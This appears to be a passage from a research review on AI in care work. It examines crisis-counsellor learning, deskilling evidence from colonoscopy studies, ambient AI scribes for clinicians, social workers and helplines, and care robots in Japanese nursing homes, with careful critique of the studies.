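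Nguyen and colleagues then tried to predict from the first 50 conversations who would improve.

1. They took the quarter of counsellors who improved most and the quarter who improved least, and paired people whose early results were similar. This left 1,488 counsellors.
2. In every early conversation that ended badly, they looked for the "downturn", the counsellor's reply around which the outlook worsened most. A forecasting model estimated the probability *P* that the person would leave abruptly, after each message. For a counsellor's reply at position *k*, the worsening is *P* after message *k* + 1 minus *P* after message *k* − 1.
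3. They found a later conversation in which someone had written something similar, and a language model summarised how the counsellor's response had changed. They trained this model to pick out the changes that distinguished people who had improved from people who hadn't.
4. They applied the trained system to changes within the first 50 conversations alone.

One counsellor who improved had at first told a suicidal texter that they were brave for being so open, and asked for their first name. Later, in a similar conversation, the counsellor offered support and asked what had happened to make the person feel this way.

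The system predicted correctly for 61.9% of counsellors, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler system that used counsellors' messages from unsuccessful conversations reached 57.5%, and one that used only their replies at downturns reached 60.3%. The test group contained about 300 counsellors, so the full system's 1.6-point lead over the replies-only system amounts to roughly five people. There is reasonable evidence that counsellors' replies at difficult moments help predict who will improve, but little evidence that tracking how they adapt to those moments adds much.

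None of this shows that bad conversations produce skill. They are evidently not enough on their own, since about 28% of the conversations in the data scored 1 or 2, and the counsellors who failed to improve had started with similar results to those who did. Bad conversations might still be necessary, but the researchers did not compare counsellors who had many with those who had few.

If counsellors do learn from failure, a copilot could prevent this learning by supplying a good reply just when they were about to send a bad one. The person in crisis would be better off, and it would be wrong to withhold that help so that a volunteer could learn from the consequences. But a crisis line could provide the copilot's help during the conversation and review the moment with the counsellor afterwards. It could also use a forecasting model to find downturns in conversations for a supervisor to discuss,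 since counsellors currently get no explicit signal that one has occurred.

If an AI answered first and kept the milder cases, beginners would face difficult conversations sooner, with fewer easy ones in between. Simulated callers could let them make mistakes more safely, as long as those callers, unlike CARE's clients, react to a lack of empathy.

### What colonoscopy shows about losing a skill

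Experienced counsellors, by contrast, risk losing skills they already have. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

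The study had no comparison centres that went without AI. Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors who were busier, or who saw different patients, might have found fewer adenomas anyway. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but not for workload. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, which was below the earlier rate without it. AI usually raises detection, so something other than a loss of unaided skill may have lowered the later rates both with and without AI.

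In a newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did not find a loss of skill. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
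|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group differed reliably between the first period and the last, but the trial was too small to rule out a fall of about five points among experienced doctors. The two studies could also both be right. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors who are used to AI help may be less attentive on days without it, then recover once they stop using it for good.

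Clinical evidence beyond these studies is scarce. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

Colonoscopy may also be a poor guide to empathy. Finding a polyp means watching a screen for something that is either there or not, and a doctor who expects a machine to mark it can look less carefully. A counsellor has to keep responding to someone who replies. Counsellors also keep listening to friends and family outside work, whereas doctors perform colonoscopies only at work. These differences suggest that empathy would fade more slowly than skill at finding polyps.

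On the other hand, a copilot that drafts whole replies takes over much more of the task than a box on a screen does. The Polish doctors also averaged 27.6 years' experience, so their results don't show how volunteers who are still learning the work would be affected.

Nobody appears to have published a test of counsellors' unaided empathy or skill after months with AI. Louie and colleagues cite studies in which live AI suggestions made learners dependent on them, and sometimes left learners worse off once the AI was gone, which is a reason to test counsellors directly. Simulated callers would make such a test fairly easy. A crisis line could give its AI copilot to a random selection of counsellors and have every counsellor talk unaided to the same simulated callers at the start and after six months, with people scoring the transcripts. Software outages have provided a rougher test of this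 kind among customer-support agents.

### Vallor's argument about moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues in *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011) and *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) that handing care to machines could affect people's moral character as well as their performance at work. She starts from Aristotle's idea that people become good by practice. People have to learn to notice what someone needs and to respond with the right feeling at the right moment, and caring for those who depend on them is one of the main ways they learn. It also teaches reciprocity, because carers come to understand that they will need care themselves one day. If machines take over enough of this work, fewer people will get the practice, and people may become worse at caring even where no machine can do it for them.

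Vallor accepts that exhausted, unsupported carers can lose the capacity for empathy and that technology might help them keep it, so she does not conclude that carers should do everything themselves. Her point matters for crisis lines because detachment is part of burnout. A counsellor handling three chats at once may learn little about compassion, and might learn more from fewer conversations with more time to think.

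Kumar and colleagues' experiment suggests another reply. Their participants had a lifetime of experience with other people's troubles, and most still responded to them poorly. A few minutes of feedback improved their responses. Practice alone may therefore teach less reliably than Vallor's argument requires, and AI could supply some of what is missing. But the experiment tested expression in a four-minute chat with a machine that had no needs. Vallor means something broader, which includes caring about the person and judging what to do for them, and someone can know the right phrases without having either ability. Kumar and colleagues conclude that empathic communication "should not be outsourced to AI".

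Vallor's argument is weakest on how much practice people can lose before it affects them. Most people who never volunteer for a crisis line still have children, parents and friends to look after, so automating the line might make little difference to their character. The argument is stronger for those who do volunteer. NEDA's helpline gave its volunteers regular practice at listening to frightened strangers. If a service replaced such volunteers with a chatbot and a few expert counsellors, tests of the remaining counsellors' skill would not measure what the volunteers had lost.

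## AI that writes up the notes for clinicians, social workers and helplines

When AI only writes up the notes, carers still hold the whole conversation, so they keep all their practice at talking to people in distress and still hear everything distressing. Any relief has to come from less typing, shorter working days, or not having to take notes while listening. Researchers have tested these tools mainly with doctors in outpatient clinics, and much less with social workers and helpline counsellors.

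### How an ambient scribe works

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a conversation and drafts a record of it. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (Morse, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the American telehealth company Included Health built for its own clinicians.

1. The software records the visit.
2. Whisper, a speech-recognition model, turns the recording into text.
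3. A language model, GPT-4o, uses the transcript to draft instructions for the patient and a note in a standard medical format. The note covers what the patient reported, what the clinician observed, the clinician's assessment and the plan.
4. The clinician checks the draft, corrects it and files it.

Dictation software only types what a clinician chooses to say. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out that an AI scribe also has to interpret the conversation, so it can leave out details, attribute a remark to the wrong person or make something up.

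At Included Health, 94% of the clinicians who answered a survey said the AI scribe reduced their mental load during visits. Only about 67 people answered, though more than 540 had tried the scribe.

### Three randomised trials

Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a rival scribe called Nabla, or carry on as usual. Over two months, physicians given a scribe used it in only about a third of visits. Nabla cut time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%), but DAX made no reliable difference. Users of both scribes reported less strain than the control group, and said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

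*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) tested another scribe, Abridge, with 66 doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners at the University of Wisconsin. They all eventually got the scribe, in three groups whose order was random, so the researchers could compare people who had it with people still waiting. Exhaustion and detachment fell, but professional fulfilment rose too little to rule out chance, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Time spent on notes fell by about 20 minutes a day. Work outside working hours seemed to fall too, but the result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded the most extreme 3% of values.

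The third trial, from early 2026, tested a chart summariser, which condenses a patient's existing record rather than writing up the visit. Chin, Zhu, Lukac and colleagues assigned 284 clinicians to have the tool or work as usual for 90 days, according to Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026). Clinicians interacted with only 14.2% of the summaries, and 57.1% raised concerns about inaccuracies or other limitations. The tool saved 1.2 seconds per encounter. Burnout scores still fell, and the improvements were close to those Lukac and colleagues found with scribes.

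| Change compared with usual work | DAX | Nabla | Chart summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | −1.7% (could be chance) | −9.5% | −1.2 seconds per encounter |
| Task load (400-point scale) | −39.9 | −31.7 | −27.4 |
| Work exhaustion (4-point scale) | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.24 |

The confidence intervals for Nabla's task load and exhaustion scores just include zero, so these results are less certain than DAX's. Even so, the scribe that saved no measurable time did at least as well on strain as the one that saved time, so time saved can't be the main reason people felt better.

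One possible reason is that a scribe reduces mental effort. A doctor who doesn't have to remember details for the note can concentrate on the patient, even if checking the draft later takes as long as writing the note would have. This fits what the Wisconsin practitioners told interviewers, but it doesn't explain the findings on the chart summariser well, because clinicians mostly ignored that tool.

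The other possible reason is that people rate their work more favourably when their employer has just given them something meant to help. Everyone in these trials knew whether they had the tool, and those without it may have been disappointed. Randomisation doesn't remove this effect. A better trial would give the control group a different new tool, such as improved note templates, and follow everyone for a year to see who resigned.

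Neither scribe trial measured secondary traumatic stress. A scribe might ease a social worker's exhaustion without reducing the after-effects of hearing how a child was hurt.

### Why studies without a control group can mislead

Studies that survey clinicians before and after they get an AI scribe report large falls in burnout. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson et al., 2025) reports that burnout among 263 clinicians in six American health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days. At two other systems, Mass General Brigham and Emory, it fell from 51% to 29%, according to UCSF DoC-IT's *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout*.

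These falls look much larger than a change of 0.3 on a four-point scale, partly because of how the researchers present the results. If many people score just above the cut-off for burnout, a small average improvement can move a lot of them below it. In the Wisconsin trial, the share of people with high exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, as large a drop as in the uncontrolled studies. Those percentages match 37 of 66 people and 23 of 65, so they probably compare everyone at the start with everyone at the end, rather than comparing the randomised groups.

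Uncontrolled studies can also overstate the benefit. People are more likely to volunteer to try an AI scribe when their paperwork is at its worst, and some would have felt better a month later anyway. A quieter season or a new colleague could also help. A control group would show how much people improve without the tool.

Low response rates are another problem. Only 11% of clinicians responded at Emory, while at Mass General Brigham 30% responded after 42 days and 22% after 84, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI reduces clinician burnout at Mass General Brigham, Emory*. Mass General Brigham has also invested in Abridge, one of the scribes it uses.

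Suppose 50 of 100 clinicians are burnt out, all 100 answer a survey before they start using an AI scribe, and nobody's burnout changes. If 20% of the burnt-out clinicians and 50% of the others answer a second survey afterwards, the replies come from 10 burnt-out clinicians and 25 others, so burnout appears to have fallen from 50% to 29%. Researchers can prevent this error by comparing each person's two answers, but people who disliked the scribe may still be less likely to reply.

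Self-reported time savings are no more reliable. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 252 physicians in which 86.5% believed they were spending less time on notes, but their beliefs had no overall relationship with the changes recorded in their computer logs.

The largest comparison of AI scribe users with non-users covers 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, relative to the change among non-users. The study's senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, said such modest savings were unlikely to fully explain the falls in burnout that earlier studies found, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*.

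*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, pooled the burnout results and calculated that the effect at a new workplace would probably fall within a range that included the possibility of no benefit. The trials are therefore decent evidence that many clinicians feel less strained in the first few months with a scribe, but a care service shouldn't expect burnout to fall by 20 percentage points.

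### How good the notes are

A study published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026 compared notes from 11 AI scribes with notes by human clinicians, using recordings of five simulated visits. Raters who didn't know who had written each note scored the AI notes lower, by up to 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). UW Medicine (2026) reports that the AI notes were especially weak in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

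The test conditions put the AI scribes at a disadvantage. According to NEJM Clinician, the recordings included two with accented speakers, one with background noise and one in which both people wore masks. The human clinicians also worked from recordings, which is easier than writing up a dozen patients from memory at the end of the day. But social workers and helplines often deal with people who are crying, whispering or speaking a second language, so the difficult recordings may be more relevant to their work.

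In the Wisconsin trial, notes scored 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy, but a language model did the scoring. The lowest score, 3.97, was for drawing information together.

### Transcription in British social work

Social workers in Britain have taken up these tools quickly. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities were using the same tool in 2025. Imogen Parker, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, writes that social workers spend only about 20% of their week face to face with the people they support.

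Dumfries and Galloway, a large rural council area in Scotland, shows why managers want the tools. Its social work director, Stephen Morgan, described the council's experience in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a February 2026 webinar. The council had found its children's social workers were working an average of nine unpaid hours a week. It couldn't afford more administrators without cutting frontline posts, so it tried a transcription tool called Magic Notes in its adult protection team. Morgan said the tool saved up to nine hours a week on average and staff felt less stressed and anxious. The council then trained 1,100 people across the service, and about 300 of them now use it regularly.

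Nine hours is far more than any doctor saved in the trials, although social workers may have more to write. The council had no comparison group, but it plans to repeat its original time-use study after the tool has been in full use for a year, which should give a better estimate.

The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 people at 17 local authorities, mostly social workers who had used such tools. Its researcher Oliver Bruff told the same webinar that some had halved the time they spent on documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. Several described large improvements in their lives outside work. One said, "I'm not turning my laptop on at the weekend," according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*.

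Even enthusiasts had found errors. One social worker's draft indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned any. Other drafts contained wrong names, "gibberish", or a digression about a cat. One interviewee called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

Some of these errors reach official files. Bruff said that nobody reported overlooking errors in their own records, but several had seen missed errors in colleagues' records. Some people must therefore be overconfident about their own checking, which ranges from a two-minute skim to a line-by-line review that uses up all the time the tool saved. A false statement about suicide could influence a decision about someone's care years later, and adults who grew up in care sometimes read their files to understand their childhood.

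### Who answers for a false record

Local authorities and the companies that sell AI note-writing tools currently rely on the social worker to check the draft. The British Association of Social Workers advises that whoever uses the tool is ultimately accountable, according to Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for errors the software introduced. It wants regulators and local authorities to write guidance that makes responsibilities clear.

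It is reasonable to expect a social worker to catch an invented suicide risk, because they were in the room, but not to catch every kind of error. Parker gives the example of a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries. If a tool consistently described women's needs a little more mildly than men's, each record could look fine on its own. The pattern would appear only when someone compared hundreds of records, which a council or regulator can do but a social worker with 20 cases can't.

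The public seems to care a great deal about whether social workers check AI summaries. Jed Meers, a law lecturer at the University of York, told the webinar about an experiment in which carers in England read about an assessment of someone's care needs. The social worker either took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked its summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Carers rated the process much lower in the last version. They rated the checked AI version higher than handwritten notes for transparency and for collecting enough information to make a fair decision, but lower for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case.

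Recording can also change the conversation. Some social workers said children were uncomfortable with a recording device because it reminded them of police interviews. Others wouldn't use one with a person who had paranoia. In these cases the social worker has to write the note without AI, often after one of the more demanding visits.

### Summaries for child helplines

Helpline counsellors also have to write up each contact, choose categories for the caller's problems and fill in forms. Tech Matters' *Designing Trustworthy AI for Helplines for Automated Data Entry* describes an AI feature in Aselo, an open-source contact-centre system for helplines that support children and families. The counsellor clicks once to get a three-paragraph summary of the conversation and can edit it before saving. Tech Matters removes identifying details from conversations before experimenting with them, and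 the companies that supply the AI models don't keep the text.

Counsellors rated about 60% of the summaries during the test period and called 81% of those "very accurate", which is about half of all the summaries. The most common complaint was that three paragraphs were too many for a very short conversation.

The feature slightly reduced the time counsellors spent on paperwork after a chat, with more wrap-ups of less than 30 seconds and fewer of two minutes or more. Tech Matters regards this as an improvement, and for routine contacts it probably is. But 30 seconds is barely enough to read a three-paragraph summary, let alone compare it with a long conversation about abuse. Counsellors often saved the summaries largely unchanged, which could mean that the drafts were good or that counsellors had stopped checking them carefully.

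A shorter wrap-up may also remove a pause, because writing notes after a distressing chat, though it is work, gives counsellors a few minutes before they have to help someone new. If the next child comes through as soon as the form is complete, a helpline that saves its counsellors two minutes of typing should consider giving them that time as a break. Tech Matters didn't report any measure of strain.

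The developers had expected AI to be more useful for choosing categories, since one helpline has 163 of them. At two of the three helplines that tested it, a model did better than always guessing the three most common categories. But counsellors said the long list didn't overwhelm them, because they mostly used a few familiar categories. They instead struggled to remember how similar categories differed. Tech Matters has paused the AI work on categories and is redesigning the categories with the helplines.

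### Where the saved time goes

In the best-observed study, the time saved on documentation went to patients. Tan and Heng (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, had observers time nine clinicians in Singapore over 169 consultations. With a scribe, documentation took 4.5 minutes per consultation instead of 5.3, and clinicians made eye contact for 77.1% of the time instead of 69.6%. Patients may well value the extra attention, but neither the consultations nor the total time per patient got shorter, and the clinicians didn't go home earlier.

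In the American comparison of 8,581 clinicians, adopters saw half a patient more per week. If they worked four eight-hour clinic days a week, they saved about an hour on documentation, and the extra half-visit would take up perhaps a quarter of that hour. Another American study matched scribe users with similar colleagues and found that notes took less time per patient but after-hours work on records increased.

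Employers can also use AI note-writing to cut costs. At the University of Wisconsin's health system, the number of clinicians using virtual scribes, people who write notes remotely, fell from 250 to 35, and costs fell by $4.4 million. The clinicians may be less exhausted, but the human scribes have lost much of their work.

British social workers have mostly been able to decide for themselves how to use the time saved. Some go home on time, some clear backlogs, and some talk more with the children they support. One social worker started messaging the children to ask how school had gone, which she had never had time to do. Another reported seeing four times as many people a month.

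This freedom may not last. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, one manager wanted to test whether AI would let staff make two home visits a day instead of one, and others described pressure to show a financial return. Morgan said that Dumfries and Galloway had ruled out using the tool to cut costs, but that some other areas had given social workers more cases.

If social workers made twice as many home visits, they would encounter the troubles of twice as many families each day. Typing is tiring but less distressing than visiting a neglected child, so a worker who replaced an hour of typing with an hour of visits could end up under more strain. The additional families would benefit, and a council with a waiting list may decide that this matters more. It should then describe the tool as a way to reach more people, not as a well-being measure for staff.

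### Is writing the note part of thinking about the person?

Writing a note forces people to decide what was important. A social worker who writes up a visit may notice that a mother's account doesn't match her son's, or realise that they forgot to ask who else lives in the house. They may never notice these things if software writes the note. Social Work with Adults' *Innovation, AI and social work practice* (2026), a post on a British government blog, warns that an attempt to reduce administration can easily spread into practice. Some of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees also worried about losing their professional judgement and their own voice.

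Morgan replies that the tool is a Dictaphone and a typist in one. He used to dictate notes for an administrator to type, and nobody thought this stopped him from thinking. But he had to compose those notes himself, whereas Magic Notes works from the conversation and, by Morgan's account, lists the agreed actions after a supervision meeting. Summing up an hour's discussion is part of the thinking, even if the social worker edits the result.

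But writing notes by hand can also interfere with thinking. Morgan said that staff used to spend 30 to 40% of some complex meetings taking notes, and the clinicians in Singapore looked at their patients more when they had a scribe. Someone who pays closer attention may notice the inconsistency during the visit, when they can still ask about it. Exhausted staff who write their notes at midnight are also unlikely to do their best thinking.

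No study in this area seems to have tested whether carers understand people less well when AI writes their notes. A simple test would be to randomly choose which visits a social worker records with the tool, then ask the worker a week later, without the file, what the main risks were and what they planned to do. Researchers should test newly qualified staff separately, since experienced social workers may assess a family in their heads while beginners still need to do it on paper.

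Parker reports that some social workers already use the tools to take notes while travelling between appointments. This largely avoids the problem if they dictate their own account of the visit, because they still have to decide what mattered and the software only types it up.

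## Care robots and monitoring in Japanese nursing homes

The Japanese government has tried for more than a decade to have machines do some of the work in nursing homes, such as lifting residents out of bed and checking at night that nobody has fallen. Studies of the results disagree. Economists who surveyed hundreds of nursing homes found that those with robots had more staff and less trouble keeping them, while an ethnographer who spent months in one home found that robots made extra work.

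### Why Japan subsidises care robots

*Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) cites official projections that Japan will be short 570,000 care workers by 2040. Care workers on hourly pay earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, 63 yen more than the average minimum wage. In a government survey, 14.3% of those who had left the job blamed back pain. Immigration has filled little of the gap, with about 57,000 foreign care workers in 2023, less than 3% of the care workforce, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

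Managers have few ways to raise pay. They set wages, but the government sets the price of care. Homes that offer long-term care are about 97% full, so they can't earn much more by taking extra residents. The standard rule also requires at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents.

In 2015 Japan's central government began giving the 47 prefectural governments money they could use to subsidise robots. In 2017 a subsidy typically covered half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). About a quarter of the nursing homes surveyed that year had at least one robot.

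| Type of robot | Homes using it in 2017 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 14.9% | Alerts staff when a resident gets out of bed or falls |
| Transfer aid | 7.7% | Helps staff to lift and move residents |
| Mobility | 5.3% | Helps residents to walk, bathe or use the toilet |
| Communication | 2.8% | Offers company and conversation |

Many of these machines don't look like robots. A monitoring robot is typically a video device or a bed pad with sensors that track movement and sleep.

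### What changed in homes that added robots

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) used surveys of Japanese nursing homes from early 2020 and 2022. A 10% increase in a home's robots was associated with 0.24% more employment. The link was strongest for monitoring robots, of which homes had an average of 7.7 in 2020. Doubling that number was associated with about 3% more care staff, or 1.2 people. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston published the study in a journal in 2025 and summarised it for the Cato Institute.

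Workers also left at a lower rate as homes adopted more robots. Retention improved most among non-regular workers, who have flexible, often part-time contracts with fewer benefits.

Residents seemed to benefit from most types of robot. Staff used restraints less, and fewer residents had bed sores. The drop in restraint is plausible because sensors can alert staff when a confused resident gets up, giving them an alternative to restraint. ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024) reports a 26% drop in bed sores and a 7% drop in falls at night. Mobility robots, however, were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail residents tried to do more with unfamiliar equipment.

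All of these results are associations. A well-run home may buy robots and also treat its staff better in other ways. In the 2017 survey, 59% of homes with robots were improving wages to keep staff, compared with 45% of homes without them. That difference alone could reduce resignations. The period between the two later surveys also included the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, which affected staffing and care.

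Homes with more monitoring and transfer robots had 3% more care staff, but they also tended to have more residents and longer waiting lists. Some of the extra staff may have been looking after extra residents, so each worker's load was not necessarily lighter.

### Using subsidies to separate cause from effect

Eggleston, Iizuka and two colleagues tried to isolate the effect of robots using 2017 data on 857 nursing homes. Some prefectures planned to subsidise no robots that year, while one planned to subsidise 1.16 per nursing home. A home's chance of getting a robot therefore depended partly on its location. Economists call such an outside influence an instrumental variable. The method has three steps, shown here for whether managers reported a problem retaining staff.

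1. Measure how far the subsidies changed adoption. Each additional planned robot per home raised the chance that a home had a robot by 43 percentage points. The average plan was 0.21 robots per home, so it raised adoption by about 9 points compared with no plan.
2. Measure how the outcome differed between generous and less generous prefectures. Working back from the published estimates, an average plan went with a fall of about 2.3 points in the share of managers who reported a problem.
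3. Divide the second number by the first. The result, 2.3/9.0, is about 0.26. A home that adopted robots because of the subsidy became 26 percentage points less likely to report a problem.

The calculation gives the effect of robots only if prefectures with generous subsidies didn't differ from the others in some other way that affected staffing. Eggleston and colleagues compared prefectures on measures such as income, unemployment and the number of older people, and found no difference significant at the 5% level. With only 47 prefectures, though, they could easily have missed one. The calculation also depends on the subsidies having affected staffing only through robots. Prefectures used the same fund to recruit workers and improve buildings, so the researchers adjusted for both.

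Municipalities ask nursing homes which robots they intend to adopt before planning subsidies, according to the appendix to the May 2026 working paper by Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, an earlier version of the article. This creates a harder problem, because a prefecture with many ambitious, well-managed homes might plan more subsidies, and those homes might keep their staff better even without robots.

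The retention result is also imprecise. About a third of managers called retention a problem, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a reduction of 2 percentage points to a reduction of 50. Robots had no reliable effect on the rate at which workers left. The main evidence of relief is therefore managers' opinions about retention, which are weaker evidence than a fall in resignations and do not directly measure burnout.

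The estimates for staff numbers are much larger than a simple comparison of homes with and without robots would suggest.

| Difference in staff with robots | Simple comparison | Using subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| All care workers | +4% (could be chance) | +32% |
| All nurses | +7% | +47% |
| Regular care workers | +3% (could be chance) | −8% (could be chance) |
| Non-regular care workers | +8% (could be chance) | +189% |

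These percentages differ from those in the article, which reports 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. The researchers estimated effects on the logarithm of staff numbers, so a coefficient *b* means a proportional change of *e*^*b* − 1. They reported the coefficients directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small effects. The article describes the coefficient for non-regular care workers, 1.062, as roughly doubling their number, but it implies nearly tripling it.

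That is hard to believe, because the average home had about 12 non-regular care workers, and a few bed sensors are unlikely to have led it to hire more than 20 others. Generous prefectures probably differed in some way the researchers didn't account for. The increase in total care staff also appears only after they adjust for how many residents a home has at each level of need. That adjustment is sensible, because larger homes need more people, but the result then depends on getting it right.

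Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* is too confident when it says the method isolates the causal effect by comparing "staffing trends". The survey covered a different set of homes each year, so the researchers couldn't follow any of them over time. They tried to repeat the analysis for 2018, but by then so many prefectures offered subsidies that too little variation remained.

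The evidence that robots didn't replace workers is more convincing. Neither the surveys nor the subsidy study found a fall in total care staff. But all the growth in staff was in non-regular jobs, and ITIF reports that full-time care workers fell by 3% in the later surveys. The data also count people rather than hours, so if a home replaces one full-time worker with two part-timers, its headcount rises even if the amount of care stays the same.

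### Lower pay for nurses

A 2021 version of the subsidy study also found that regular nurses earned less in homes that adopted robots. Neither the main text of the May 2026 working paper nor the article published in August discusses this result, but an appendix table in the working paper still gives a coefficient of −0.269 for nurses' monthly pay, a reduction of about 24%. Care workers' pay showed no reliable change.

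Eggleston and colleagues suggest in the appendix that nurses may earn less because they work fewer night shifts. If so, some nurses may have welcomed the change despite the lower pay. But the survey didn't record hours, so this explanation is a guess. The pay estimate also has the same weaknesses as the staffing estimate, and in the simple comparison, nurses earned about the same in homes with and without robots. Even so, a study that presents robots as good for workers should discuss a possible 24% pay cut in its main text.

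### The home where robots made work

The ethnographer James Wright reached a much less favourable conclusion in his book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). He spent seven months in one care home, watching staff work before, during and after their use of three robots. In AAGE's interview *Relatives and Robots*, he names them: Hug, which lifts people; Paro, a robotic seal that responds to touch and sound; and Pepper, a humanoid that led recreation.

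Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes Wright: "The care robots themselves required care." Staff had to fetch the robots, start them up, repeatedly explain them to residents, watch them in use, clean them and put them away. The director decided that none of the three robots had saved enough work, and the home stopped using them.

Gulf Today's *AI is coming for our aging parents, ready or not* (2026) describes a visit to a Japanese facility where the robot Pepper, which its maker has discontinued, led an exercise class with the help of a human handler, who did the same movements beside it. The class therefore took as much of the handler's time as it would have without a robot.

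Research elsewhere offers limited evidence that robots save work. A 2024 review of nursing staff's views, led by Katie Trainum, found that staff wanted robots as assistants. But according to Eggleston and colleagues, few studies in the field have shown a consistent reduction in workload, and most homes outside Japan have only experimented with robots.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies looking at different types of robot. Wright studied machines that someone had to bring to a resident and operate. The surveys found the strongest results for monitoring robots, which stay by the bed and need attention mainly when they send an alert, so a home could reasonably keep its bed sensors even if it returned its Pepper robot.

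The findings on lifting robots are harder to explain, because these robots appear in both kinds of research. In a January 2020 survey of more than 700 managers, 87.6% agreed that lifting robots not worn by the worker reduced physical burden, yet the home Wright studied stopped using its lifting robot, Hug. The survey finding concerns strain rather than time. In a government pilot study in 40 homes, care workers said that such lifts took time to use but made transfers safer. Whether a worker uses one may therefore depend on how much their back aches and how many people are waiting for breakfast.

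Timing also matters, because Wright observed a trial, when staff had to learn to use the robots and fit them into an established routine. Homes that had used robots for years would already have done this. Better technology can't be the whole explanation, because the subsidy study found favourable results in 2017, when most homes had no robots.

The surveys may also miss failures. If a home tries a robot and returns it, a later survey counts that home among those without robots. The homes that still have robots are disproportionately those where the robots worked.

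Staff numbers are also ambiguous evidence. Eggleston and colleagues interpret higher employment and easier retention as signs that robots reduce the burden on staff. But employment could also rise because homes hire part-timers to set up, clean and explain the robots. Lower turnover fits the first interpretation better. To choose between them with confidence, researchers would need to record how many hours staff work per resident and what they do in that time.

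Wright also worries that robots could make it easier to bring in migrant carers who share little language with residents, while making care jobs less secure and less valued. The subsidy study supports only part of this. Homes with robots were more likely to employ foreign workers (21% compared with 14%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers used the subsidies to estimate the robots' effect. The growth in non-regular contracts fits his concern about job security.

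### Lifting, watching and comforting

Robots and sensors have taken over some of the lifting and much of the routine watching at night. Sensors can reduce walking and also mental strain, because a worker on the night shift no longer has to wonder whether a resident is lying on the floor. The handover to a person is simple because the sensor sends an alert and someone nearby goes to look.

Managers seem to see more benefit from monitoring robots than workers do. In the 2020 survey, 72.1% of managers agreed that the robots relieve workers' mental stress. In a government survey of workers who had used them, 42% said the robots reduced psychological burden, and 32% said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. The surveys asked different questions of different people, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

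Human workers still do most of the comforting. Few homes had communication robots in 2017, and Wright's account suggests that Paro and Pepper needed a worker alongside them. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser describes an exception, a Tokyo facility where a doll-sized robot sings pop songs and leads simple stretches while staff do more urgent tasks. This frees some time, but leading a singalong is one of the more pleasant parts of the job, and it is much easier to automate than calming a resident with dementia who wants to go home.

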